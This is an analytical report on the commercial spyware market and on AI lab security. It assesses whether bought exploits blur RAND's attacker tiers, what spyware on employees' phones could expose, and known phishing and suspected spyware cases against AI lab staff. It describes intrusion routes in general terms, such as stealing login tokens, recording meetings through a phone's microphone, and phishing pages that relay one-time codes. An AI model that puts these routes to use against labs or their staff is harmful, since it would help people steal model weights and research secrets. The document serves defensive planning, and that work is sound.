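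Both readings can be true because the restraints act mainly on companies, while the demand comes from governments. When a vendor fails, its researchers can find another employer and its customers can find another supplier. The restraints seem to have made selling spyware riskier and perhaps more expensive. Little evidence suggests that they have stopped a determined government from buying it, unless that government depends on American approval.

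### Can a private client get government-grade spyware?

There is no well-documented public case of a company or private individual buying its own licence for current, top-grade phone spyware. There is better evidence that people have used a government's licence for private ends.

In the clearest example, the High Court in London found in 2021 that agents of Sheikh Mohammed, the ruler of Dubai, had probably used Pegasus on the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, and two of her lawyers while the couple were in court over their children. The sheikh is also a head of government, so this wasn't a private purchase, but the lawsuit was private and the hacking reached the other side's lawyers, as it often does when litigants hire email hackers.

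The suspected soda industry case in Mexico is closer to commercial use, but the evidence is circumstantial. Mexican prosecutors also accused a former employee of a private company of using Pegasus to spy on the journalist Carmen Aristegui, but a court acquitted him in January 2024. His trial is the nearest thing to a test of whether private firms have operated Pegasus themselves.

Theft is another possible route to spyware. In 2018 Israeli prosecutors charged a former NSO employee with stealing the company's code and trying to sell it for $50 million. The person he approached reported him to NSO. Anyone who bought the code would soon have needed new exploits.

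Vendors also have strong commercial reasons to refuse private clients. Selling Pegasus to a company would break the terms of NSO's export licences and endanger all its government contracts for the sake of one customer. These reasons are weaker for a broker in a country with few controls, or for a vendor already under sanctions and short of money.

The lack of a proven case is only moderate evidence that direct sales don't happen. Investigators detect few infections and often can't identify the customer, so they might never discover a private buyer who used the spyware sparingly.

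A commercial rival acting alone probably can't get Pegasus and would find it easier to hire email hackers. But if a government that buys Pegasus owns or funds the rival, or wants it to succeed, the rival may not need its own licence, because the government's intelligence service could do the hacking and pass on the results.

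## Does this market make attacker tiers unreliable?

AI labs use lists of attackers sorted by skill to decide how much security is enough. A small government that has few hackers but holds a Pegasus licence is hard to place on such a list, and so is a company that receives stolen data from a friendly intelligence service. It therefore matters whether the lists can still be used to predict what each kind of attacker can do.

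### RAND's five tiers

RAND (2024) designed five attacker tiers for a study of how to protect model weights, after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It calls the tiers operational capacities, numbered OC1 to OC5. Each describes the most capable operation in that tier.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
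| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable hacker | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access to the organisation | Criminal groups, industrial espionage organisations, disgruntled employees |
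| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Each tier has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection a system needs against attackers in that tier. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same tiers and extends RAND's work from model weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress.

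OC3 is the most mixed tier. RAND grouped industrial espionage organisations with criminal hackers, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees because defending against each takes a similar investment, although the measures differ.

The tiers rate operations, not attackers. The same government can spend years and a lot of money on one target and a few weeks on another. RAND estimates that the leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the few operations those states care about most. Each tier has a title, such as "Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" for OC3, but RAND treats the titles only as examples, and the definition applies when the two disagree.

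### How Anthropic has used attacker categories

Labs tend to describe attackers by type rather than by how many people and how much money they have. RAND noted in 2024 that AI companies' voluntary safety policies often define their levels by the attackers a model should be secure against.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, required a security standard called ASL-3 for certain powerful models, including any that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own label and is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic applied the standard to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed it.

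Under ASL-3, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected" against most attackers who tried to steal model weights. These included corporate espionage teams, criminal groups, hacktivists, terrorists, most employees, and state hackers who used broad, untargeted methods. The policy excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, employees with access to the systems that process the weights, and "a small number (~10)" of non-state actors that had state-level resources or backing and could develop new attack chains using zero-days.

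The ten or so non-state actors presumably include the leading spyware vendors. But vendors develop exploits mostly for other people to use, and around 100 governments now have commercial spyware. There may well be only ten such developers, but more attackers than that could use a new exploit chain. If a corporate espionage team somehow got hold of one, it would be in scope as a type of attacker, but Anthropic would not have promised to stop the method it used.

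Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This assumes that attackers who are good at hacking are also good at making weapons. An agency that can build its own zero-day chains probably belongs to a state with plenty of scientists, and that state would gain little from a model that helps beginners. A government that bought its hacking tools may have far fewer scientists and gain more from the model.

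The gap is less serious if Anthropic is right about how such a model would cause harm. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says the main danger is large numbers of people using the model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of getting round those safeguards, than through theft.

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, no longer lists attackers. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and presents stronger security as an industry-wide recommendation. For instance, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace rare experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyses the February 2026 rewrite behind these changes, points out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections.

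Anthropic stopped specifying lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid. It now wants developers to make a convincing case that their models are safe, including which attackers they can stop. Labs have more freedom under this approach, but they still have to judge what those attackers can do.

Anthropic also still uses the old division when it describes its current security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that description on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that the ASL-3 protections still cover criminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day chains. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. Whether Anthropic claims it can stop an attacker therefore depends largely on whether the attacker has a new chain.

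### The argument that purchase blurs the tiers

The case against tiers has four steps:

1. A lab usually can't see an attacker's skill in advance, so it estimates that skill from who the attacker is and how much it can spend.
2. The estimate is fairly good if attackers have to build their own capability, because that takes trained people and years of work.
3. Vendors, brokers and contractors sell capability to attackers who could not have built it.
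4. An attacker from a lower tier can therefore carry out one step of an operation as well as an attacker from a higher tier.

The prices below make it possible to test this against RAND's budgets.

| Purchase | Price | Lowest tier whose budget covers it |
|---|---|---|
| DarkSword, the leaked iPhone exploit kit | Free | OC1 |
| One email account from BellTroX | A few thousand dollars | OC2 |
| One "priority" email account from BellTroX | Up to $20,000 | OC3 |
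| The main exploit behind the Emirati tool Karma, 2016 | About $750,000 | OC3 |
| Pegasus with zero-click attacks, Europe, 2018–2020 | $8–8.5 million | OC4 |
| Predator, 2021 offer | €13.6 million (about $16.5 million then) | OC5 |

Read literally, the last row ranks Predator's customers too high. It puts them alongside the most ambitious operations of the world's most capable states, although the product was for governments that could not do the work themselves. This reading counts the cost of the whole system towards one operation, but RAND's budgets cover only "the specific operation". From OC2 upwards, the attackers also start with infrastructure they already have.

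If a government has already bought Predator for its police and paid for the right to attack phones abroad, another 100 infections would cost about €9,000 each, and €9,000 is close to OC2's entire budget. RAND similarly argues that once state hackers in general have paid for a capability, using it again costs much less than the full price suggests.

Suppose this government has ten capable hackers and decides to spy on an AI lab. Its staff and its spending on the operation put it in OC3. But it can attack a researcher's phone with exploits that ten people probably couldn't have developed in several months. To move from the phone into the lab's network, it has to rely on its own ten hackers.

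A government without a system would have to spend far more. Pegasus with zero-click attacks would take up most of an OC4 budget, and the government would not get the 100 specialists of an OC4 operation with it. The operation would have an OC4 budget, OC3 staffing and perhaps an ability to attack phones that is above OC4. Such an uneven attacker doesn't fit RAND's scale, because each tier by definition includes everything the tiers below it can do.

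The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. An amateur in OC1 could afford two tools that RAND found: a $400-a-month phishing service that could get past two-step login checks, and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

### What a buyer still can't do

Customers who buy spyware can't necessarily use it on every target. NSO's limits on where its customers can attack should help most employees of American labs while they are in the United States, but the limits are less useful to people in other countries, such as staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters.

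Vendors' reluctance to sell to private buyers gives labs a better reason to keep rival companies in a lower tier. A corporate espionage team could still hire email hackers, or use a leaked kit such as Coruna against outdated phones. The market has therefore changed the tiers for attackers without government backing less than one might expect from the number of vendors.

Hacking a phone also leaves an attacker far from stealing a model's weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and RAND's SL2 already requires labs to keep them on servers, not on employees' devices. When rating attacks, RAND's experts counted one as successful only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so taking over a device with no useful access did not count.

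Hacking one device can sometimes bring attackers closer to a company's sensitive material. RAND describes how attackers broke into the personal computer of an employee at LastPass, which makes a password manager. They recorded the employee's password as it was typed, then used it to reach sensitive company material. A hacked phone could give attackers similar access if it holds login tokens or approves logins. But they would still need to know what to do inside the network, and the lab would have more chances to notice them.

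Algorithmic insights are more exposed than weights because compromising a phone may be enough to steal them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can explain a valuable insight in a short conversation, so methods that are only an early step towards stealing weights may be enough to steal an insight. The market therefore reduces the reliability of attacker tiers more when a lab uses them to protect its ideas than when it uses them to protect its weights.

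Most other operations need several methods. RAND lists 38 that could help an attacker steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and planting devices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 for stealing insights and stress that these are "individual techniques, not complete operations". Phone spyware improves an attacker's chances with a few of them. For example, it can provide material for blackmailing an employee, but it doesn't provide a person to meet them.

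The number of exploits matters too. RAND argues that defending against an attacker with two zero-days is very different from defending against one with fifty. Monitoring software and a second layer of defence may stop an attacker with two, but an attacker with fifty may have a way past each of them. In 2024, RAND estimated that a single zero-day cost between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the product. At the top price, an OC4 budget would buy four, and fifty would cost $125 million, which only an OC5 operation could afford. Fifty of the cheapest would cost $500,000, within OC3's budget, but they would probably be for products that few targets use or that are easy to attack.

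Some states don't have to buy zero-days one at a time. Chinese law requires researchers to report new vulnerabilities to the government, so RAND expects the government to know about most zero-days reported from China before anyone fixes them. No private vendor sells comparable access. RAND also says that vulnerabilities a state discovers itself tend to stay secret longer than those it buys. A vendor's customers can all lose the same exploit in one day.

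AI may weaken the argument that buyers lack the other skills. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, a 2026 report on misuse of Anthropic's Claude models concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers used to have over lone criminals. Its cases include a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran an "exploit foundry". WDBO, a Florida radio station, lists spyware vendors among the users Anthropic caught.

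*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) had already questioned whether defenders can judge how dangerous an attacker is by the attacker's technical sophistication or range of methods. It drew on a year of Anthropic's investigations into people who used AI for hacking.

If this is right, a government could buy the phone exploits and use AI for much of the work that its ten hackers can't do. But neither AI nor spyware supplies everything in RAND's upper tiers, since OC4 operations can include physical break-ins, human agents and the interception of a country's communications. AI has probably narrowed the gap between tiers most in work done entirely on computers, such as finding flaws and moving through a network.

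### RAND's reply

RAND's tiers can account for purchased exploits because they rate an operation by what the attackers can do, whether they wrote an exploit or bought it. The 2024 study says, "The form of acquisition may not directly matter to someone securing a system." RAND also cites NSO as an example of a private company that for years let its clients take over any iPhone.

RAND also tells labs at SL3, the level meant to stop industrial espionage organisations, to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, including zero-days. A corporate spy with a bought exploit would therefore still be an SL3 threat. RAND asks for more here than Anthropic's 2025 policy did, because that policy covered corporate espionage teams but not the actors who develop new zero-day chains.

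RAND suggests matching attackers who fit no tier well to the closest one, then adjusting the defences. That would work for the government with ten hackers and a spyware licence, which the lab could treat as OC3 in general and as a stronger attacker when protecting phones.

The reply works for the definitions but not for the way people tend to use them. A lab has to choose its defences before it knows about a particular operation, so it starts by asking who might attack. The list in Anthropic's 2025 policy consisted almost entirely of kinds of attacker. Once a lab has placed a government in OC3, it can easily forget that the government may have bought new capabilities since.

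### Three ways to repair the tiers

One fix is to apply RAND's scheme as written and rate whole operations rather than countries. A lab would describe a plausible operation, including anything the attackers could buy or already own, and then assign it a tier such as OC3 or OC4. This keeps the single scale, which is useful when a lab has to explain its security to a government or the public. But the lab has to guess what a secretive government has bought, so two careful security teams could easily reach different answers.

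Rating each step separately would describe buyers more accurately. RAND's experts already scored how feasible each method was for each tier, from 1 to 5. A lab could raise the scores for hacking phones and email, where attackers can buy help, and leave the scores for physical break-ins unchanged. It would then see that the government with ten hackers is dangerous to a researcher's phone but much less dangerous to a guarded data centre.

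This takes more work, and someone has to update the scores as prices change, exploits leak, and new vendors offer methods that used to be out of reach. RAND's scores also represent the most capable attacker in each tier, so they may already include some buyers, and raising them without checking could count the same purchase twice. Dozens of scores are also harder to put into a public promise than one level.

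The simplest fix is to assume that every attacker above a stated budget has bought access. RAND's SL3 already comes close to assuming this for zero-days. A lab would then plan for an attacker to control some employees' phones, and try to make sure that this doesn't give the attacker the weights or the lab's most valuable ideas. It wouldn't need to know which government owns Pegasus or which vendor is supplying that government this year.

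It is hard to choose a budget that separates the tiers. A $5 million threshold would include a government buying Pegasus from scratch but miss one that already has a licence and spends €9,000 on the next target. Lowering the threshold to $10,000 would include that government, but also many private hackers who have no known way to get a current zero-click chain. For phone spyware, whether a government is behind the operation is a better dividing line than money.

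A lab could therefore assume that any government-backed attacker can take over an up-to-date phone, unless it has good reason to think otherwise. It could assume that everyone else has access to leaked exploits for outdated phones and can hire people to break into email. The first assumption would overestimate some governments, which have no such spyware. But planning this way should require little extra from a lab that already meets SL3, since RAND expects such a lab to plan for attackers who have taken over employees' devices.

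This rule would work best alongside RAND's tiers, which are still useful for judging a whole attempt to steal weights, where staff, time and access matter as much as any single exploit. For phones, the lab would use the simpler assumption and change it if evidence appeared that vendors were selling current exploits to private clients.

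## What could an attacker learn about an AI lab from an employee's phone?

A lab that assumes government-backed attackers can take over its employees' phones needs to know what those attackers could learn from them. That depends partly on the lab's own rules, since a phone without work accounts has no work email to steal. But every phone has a microphone, and most people take their phones to meetings.

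### What is on the phone

| On the phone | What an attacker could get | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Work chat and email | Research results, legal advice, who works on what | Stealing ideas, writing convincing phishing emails |
| Login approvals and session tokens | A way into the owner's accounts | Getting into the lab's systems |
| Conversations near the microphone | Plans, results, failed experiments | Stealing ideas |
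| Photographs of whiteboards | Diagrams, equations, settings | Stealing ideas |
| Location and contacts | Who meets whom, and where they travel | Choosing the next target, approaching someone in person |
| Private matters | Debts, affairs, illness, visa problems | Blackmail or recruitment |

Chat may be the most valuable of these, because researchers use it to explain things to each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an invented lab where somebody answers a colleague's question about a training recipe by pasting the complete recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read. An attacker who takes over any of their accounts gets the recipe. If the lab shared research only with people who need it, the colleague would get a short summary instead, and an attacker who took over her account would learn much less.

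In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story republished by The Star. The article doesn't mention a phone, but spyware on an employee's phone would have exposed the same discussions if the employee had opened the forum there.

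Details of employees' private lives could help an attacker blackmail them, even without a secret to start from. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that blackmailers often persuade someone to do a small favour that seems harmless, then reveal that it was serious, perhaps illegal, and threaten to report it. Someone's messages could help an attacker choose a person who is short of money or angry with their manager, and work out which favour to ask for.

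### Why ideas are easier to steal than weights

An hour of clear speech recorded at 16 kilobits per second takes up about 7 megabytes. One terabyte of model weights is about 140,000 times larger. A phone could send the recording in seconds without the owner noticing, but it would have trouble even storing a leading model's weights.

The recording could still be worth a lot. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was asking for government help against industrial espionage, so he had a reason to choose a striking number. But better algorithms do save a lot of money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that, between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach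 a given level of performance about every eight months.

Stolen weights are useful sooner than stolen ideas, because a thief with enough computers can run the model at once. A thief who steals an idea still needs chips, data and good engineers to use it. But a good training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Its value lasts until others discover it or something better replaces it, which for some ideas happens within weeks.

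Labs may also protect their ideas less well than their model weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls security for algorithmic secrets "likely more neglected". It doesn't measure either kind of security, but the claim is plausible because a lab can secure a few servers far more easily than all its employees' conversations.

### What RAND's study says about phones

RAND's list of ways to steal insights adds six to the 38 from its study of model weights. Five are old-fashioned spying: watching or listening from outside a building, doing so from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing people out in conversation, and learning from former employees. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

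An attacker who controls a phone or other device near sensitive work can use its camera or microphone instead of stealing files. An older entry, "surveillance via access to other devices", lists phones along with laptops, headsets, meeting-room equipment and security cameras. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this kind of spying a high priority for insights, because it may be all the attacker needs.

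There is little evidence about phones in particular. Neither of the entry's two real-world examples involves a phone or an AI lab. One concerns flaws in touch panels used in hotels and conference rooms, and the other is a break-in at a security camera company.

The ratings also have limits. They come from twenty experts, ten of whom took part at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined and converted into feasibility scores from 1 to 5. A high score therefore probably means that most of the experts thought an attack was feasible, not that the attack usually works.

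Only one participant was an expert in AI research, and the study doesn't list phone security among the participants' areas of expertise. The workshop took place ten months before Coruna and DarkSword became public. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix doesn't contain them, so outsiders can't check how the experts rated a hacked phone compared with, for example, a bribe.

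### An invented example: the planning meeting

Six people at an imaginary AI lab meet to plan its next big training run. One researcher's phone is on the table, and a foreign intelligence service has installed spyware on it. The service can see the meeting in the researcher's calendar, so it knows when to switch on the microphone.

The team explains why it is dropping a method that worked in small experiments but failed in larger ones. It then agrees on a new mix of training data, a start date and who will be in charge. Afterwards the researcher photographs the whiteboard, and the implant copies the picture.

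The intelligence service now knows what the lab will try next. It also knows about the failure, which could save a rival months of work. It doesn't have the code, or any settings that nobody read out or wrote on the board. It still needs someone who understands the discussion well enough to find the important ten minutes.

Most security measures wouldn't stop an infected phone from recording a meeting. Encrypted chat doesn't protect speech, and a phone that the company manages has the same microphone as any other. Leaving phones outside the room would work, but the ban has to cover everyone, because the attacker needs only one phone. Inviting fewer people would also help for the same reason. If each phone had a 2 percent chance of carrying an implant, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of six did would be about 11 percent.

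Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose keeping personal phones out of sensitive research areas only from the fourth of their five security levels, which is meant to defend against leading state hackers. At the third level, employees can't use their own devices for AI research, but they can bring them to meetings. If a lab chose the third level to defend against a small government with a Pegasus licence, that government could still record meetings through an employee's infected phone.

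### An invented example: the administrator's login

An administrator at the same lab controls who can use its systems. To log in, the administrator types a password on a work laptop and taps "approve" on a personal phone. An attacker has put an implant on the phone and found the work password saved there. The table lists the attacker's steps from the login to the weights.

| What the attacker tries | What could stop it |
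|---|---|
| Log in from another computer and approve the login on the hacked phone | A hardware security key, or a rule that only managed devices can log in |
| Copy the tokens that keep the phone's work apps logged in | Keeping work accounts off the phone |
| Go from the administrator's account to the servers that hold the weights | Network separation and temporary administrator rights |
| Copy the weights out of the lab | A second person's approval and limits on outgoing data |

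A hardware security key is a small device that the administrator plugs into the laptop or holds against it. It confirms the login with a secret that never leaves the key, so an attacker who controls the phone can't complete the login unless the lab still accepts phone approval as a backup for people who lose their keys. If the administrator also uses the key to log in on the phone, the implant may be able to copy the session token the phone receives. Keys also help against the cheap phishing services that get past ordinary two-step logins.

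A managed device is one whose software and settings the company controls. If the lab's login system rejects all other devices, the attacker can't log in from their own computer, even with the right password and an approval from the hacked phone. This is less effective if the phone is itself a managed device that can open the administrator's tools, because the attacker could then work from a device the login system accepts. Management software can install updates quickly, but that doesn't stop a zero-day.

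If the attacker gets through the login anyway, an ordinary office account still can't reach the servers that hold the weights, because the lab puts them on a separate part of the network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also give administrators extra rights only for a particular task and a short time. The attacker would have to wait for such a task or invent a reason for one, which would leave a record that the security team could notice.

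None of this removes the implant from the phone. Even if the attacker never reaches a server, they can keep listening to the administrator discuss how the lab's defences work.

### Whose phones matter?

A lab can closely watch the small group of people with access to weights, but many more people hear valuable ideas. Researchers are the obvious targets, especially those who lead large training projects and know which experiments failed. Executives may know less about the technical details but more about fundraising, strategy and talks with governments.

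Security staff know which weaknesses the lab hasn't fixed yet. An attacker who reads their messages during a break-in could also learn that they have noticed it and how they plan to respond.

Executives' assistants are easy to overlook. They may have no access to research, but they often manage the calendars, travel and contacts of several senior people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that capable attackers can get at devices left in hotel rooms. An itinerary would show them which hotel to target and when.

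Employees' partners and relatives have no contract with the lab, and its security team has no say over their phones. If a researcher takes a video call at home, a partner's phone in the next room could record one side of it, or both sides if the researcher uses a loudspeaker. NSO's advice to infect the people around a careful target suggests that spyware customers do consider this approach. But licences limit how many phones a customer can infect at once, and most of what a relative's phone picks up would be useless. An attacker would probably try this only after failing to infect the researcher's own phone, or if the researcher were unusually important.

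### Reasons to worry less about phones

A hacked phone is unlikely to be enough to steal a model's weights. Even with the hypothetical administrator's phone, an attacker would only get past the login, and only if the lab lets employees approve logins by phone.

People may be a better source than phones for ideas, too. The experts in RAND's study consistently named human intelligence as their biggest concern, which includes bribery, blackmail, seduction and planted job applicants, but also employees who say too much at a conference. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts insiders among the most significant risks, for both weights and other intellectual property. It cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Unlike a phone recording, an insider can copy documents, answer follow-up questions and explain why a method works.

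Attackers also have cheaper options. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 in which testers tried to see sensitive information in the offices of 46 companies just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and nearly half took less than 15 minutes. The companies weren't AI labs, whose offices may be harder to get into, but the result suggests that an attacker may not always need an expensive implant.

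These are good reasons not to treat phones as the main threat to model weights. They apply less to the theft of ideas, partly because phone spyware and human spying work well together. An intelligence service could use an employee's messages to decide whom to recruit, and the phone's location to arrange a meeting that seems accidental. Spyware also has an advantage over recruitment, because employees can report a suspicious offer but not a well-hidden implant they haven't noticed.

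## Have AI lab staff been targeted?

Hackers have sent phishing emails to people at AI companies, and American prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a meeting room. But as of early December 2026, there seems to be no public, confirmed case of spyware on an AI lab employee's phone. The closest is a disputed June 2025 finding that iVerify calls NICKNAME.

| Case | Method | Connection to AI labs | Status |
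|---|---|---|---|
| NICKNAME, 2024–2025 | Suspected zero-click attack on iPhones | At least one phone's owner was affiliated with an AI company | Apple fixed a real flaw but denies there was an attack |
| Exploit developer, 2025 | Suspected phone spyware | None | Apple warned him; no confirmed infection |
| American AI organisation, May 2024 | Malware sent by email | Fewer than ten people connected with it | Attempt |
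| OpenAI staff, 2024 | Phishing | Employees received the emails | Attempt |
| TA419, 2025–2026 | Fake login pages | The hackers posed as an Anthropic employee | Attempts on policy experts |
| OpenAI meeting room, 2026 | Hidden audio recorder | Executives used the room | Criminal case in progress |

### The NICKNAME crashes

iVerify's software collects crash logs from its customers' phones. In late 2024 it flagged some unusual crashes in imagent, the program that handles iMessage traffic on an iPhone. iVerify's *What’s in a (Nick)name*, the technical report on the crashes, covers logs from nearly 50,000 phones between April 2024 and January 2025. The crashes were extremely rare, and iVerify found them only on phones whose owners were likely targets for spies.

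iVerify (2025) announced the finding on 5 June in a blog post. It believed that somebody had targeted six phones, whose owners were affiliated with political campaigns, media organisations, AI companies and governments in the United States and the European Union. Four of the phones had the NICKNAME crashes, and two had what iVerify called clear signs of successful exploitation.

iVerify did not name the owners or their employers. Nor did it reveal what the people connected with AI companies did there, or whether either of the two phones with signs of a successful attack belonged to one of them. Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* mentions only one AI company, and counts three phones with unusual crashes rather than four. The AI connection may therefore come down to one person, who may not be a researcher.

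The suspected flaw was in a feature that lets people choose the name, photo and wallpaper their contacts see. When someone changes these, their contacts' phones can receive a "nickname update". The receiving phone checks the update's contents in BlastDoor, Apple's restricted compartment for incoming messages, then passes the result to a program called imagent, which keeps lists of updates and sends them to other parts of the phone.

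Before iOS 18.3, imagent passed on its working lists while another part of the same program could still change them. If several updates arrived in quick succession, imagent could try to read memory it had just freed. This usually crashes a program, but an attacker who controls what is in that memory can sometimes take over the program instead. In iOS 18.3, Apple made imagent pass on copies of the lists, which nothing else can change.

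An attack through this flaw would not have required the victim to tap anything. But iVerify did not report causing the crash or using it to take over a phone. In its tests, an update went through only if the sender and recipient had already been in contact. An attacker would probably also have needed several other exploits for a full attack.

### An attack or an ordinary bug?

Apple agrees that the flaw existed but denies that anyone used it. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, said that data from Apple's devices pointed to a "conventional software bug", according to SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals*. He also said iVerify had not provided meaningful technical evidence of an attack. Apple presumably has crash reports from far more phones than iVerify does but hasn't published them.

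The rarity of the crashes is weak evidence on its own, because an ordinary bug that depends on unlucky timing would also cause very few crashes. iVerify also gives inconsistent figures for their share of all crash logs. Its technical report gives less than 0.001 percent in the text and 0.0016 percent in a table, while its blog post gives 0.0001 percent.

The crashes appeared only on the phones of likely targets, which is more interesting, but how much this matters depends on what share of iVerify's users were likely targets. If one in ten were, the chance that four phones crashing at random would all belong to likely targets would be 1 in 10,000. If half were, it would be 1 in 16. iVerify says the overwhelming majority of its users are ordinary people but gives no number. It also presumably decided who counted as a likely target after it knew whose phones had crashed, which makes a pattern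 easier to find.

The best evidence comes from one phone, whose owner gave iVerify a backup and diagnostic files. About 20 seconds after an imagent crash, folders that normally hold message attachments began to change, and iVerify later found them empty. Spyware operators have removed their traces in a similar way before. More folders changed about 80 days later. iVerify writes that both episodes came exactly 20 seconds after a crash, but its published timeline supports this only for the first. It lists the second set of folder changes on day 80 and a crash-related record on day 81.

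iVerify acknowledges a harmless explanation, which is that the owner deleted a lot of messages at once. It finds this hard to accept partly because the changes happened well outside business hours, though people also tidy their phones in the evening. It could not recover enough data to decide the question, because too much time had passed between warning the owners and examining their phones.

Apple also sent a spyware warning to a senior EU government official about a month after a NICKNAME crash on the official's phone. The warning makes it more likely that somebody attacked the phone, but it doesn't show that the attack used this flaw, since a senior official could be a target of several kinds of spyware. Apple could be right about the bug even if somebody hacked the official in another way.

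iVerify says that several independent experts vetted its findings, and it names one, Patrick Wardle, a specialist in Apple security. But it describes them as confident that phone hacking is real and happening in the United States. This is a much broader claim than that somebody used the nickname flaw, and few people in the field would dispute it.

iVerify was fairly careful about its own claims. It wrote that its evidence suggested exploitation without "definitively proving" it, and the technical report expresses only "moderate confidence" that at least one phone was compromised. Both sides have a commercial interest, since iVerify gains from public concern about spyware and Apple from its phones' reputation for security. On the public evidence, a bug explains the crashes about as well as an attack does. The emptied folders fit an attack somewhat better, but they come from a single phone.

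Several things could settle the matter:

- A copy of the malicious updates or the implant, perhaps from an old backup. Citizen Lab had such copies when it identified FORCEDENTRY.
- Network records of one of the phones contacting a known spyware server.
- Apple's own crash data. If ordinary people's phones crashed in the same way about as often, the case for an attack would be much weaker.
- A test in which normal use of the feature causes the same crash on an older version of iOS.

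Even proof of an attack would not necessarily implicate a spyware vendor. iVerify noted that all six owners had some history with the Chinese Communist Party. Some were confirmed targets of Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into telephone companies, while others had been involved in business or activism that the party would care about. iVerify called this circumstantial and did not attribute the activity to anyone. If China was responsible, it may have used its own exploits, so NICKNAME would be evidence that people at AI companies face phone hacking, but not commercial spyware.

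### Apple's warning to an exploit developer

TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that Apple had warned an iPhone exploit developer that his own iPhone was the target of mercenary spyware. He had recently lost his job at Trenchant, which suspected him of leaking its tools. A first examination of the phone found no sign of infection. The examiner recommended a deeper one, but the developer was not comfortable handing over a complete backup.

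He did not work in AI, and nobody has publicly identified who targeted him. The case is relevant because he was neither a politician nor a dissident. If the attacker wanted his technical knowledge, or wanted to know whom he was talking to, a researcher at an AI lab could be targeted for the same reasons. But the attacker may have been investigating the leak, which would make the comparison much weaker.

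### Phishing and false identities

The evidence that hackers have targeted lab staff by email is much better. In May 2024, the email security company Proofpoint reported that a Chinese-speaking group had sent malware to fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name (Axios, *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*, 2024). There were so few recipients that the hackers had probably chosen each one.

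In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a group with apparent ties to China had tried to phish its employees. Fiegerman (2024) reports in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* that the hackers posed as a ChatGPT user and sent customer support emails to staff. The disguise was sensible because a company with hundreds of millions of users can't treat every message from a stranger as suspicious.

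In a more recent campaign, hackers impersonated a lab employee to target other people. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes a China-aligned group that the company calls TA419, which has been trying to steal passwords from American and Japanese think tanks, universities, law firms and defence contractors since at least April 2025. In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to a think-tank analyst who worked on AI policy. In July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

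In the attacks described in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026), the first email was a harmless invitation, for instance to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" that did not exist. Anyone who replied got a link to a fake login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. The page forwarded everything the victim typed, including any one-time code, to Microsoft, so the login succeeded. The hackers kept the session cookie, and the page ticked "Keep me signed in" so the stolen session would last longer.

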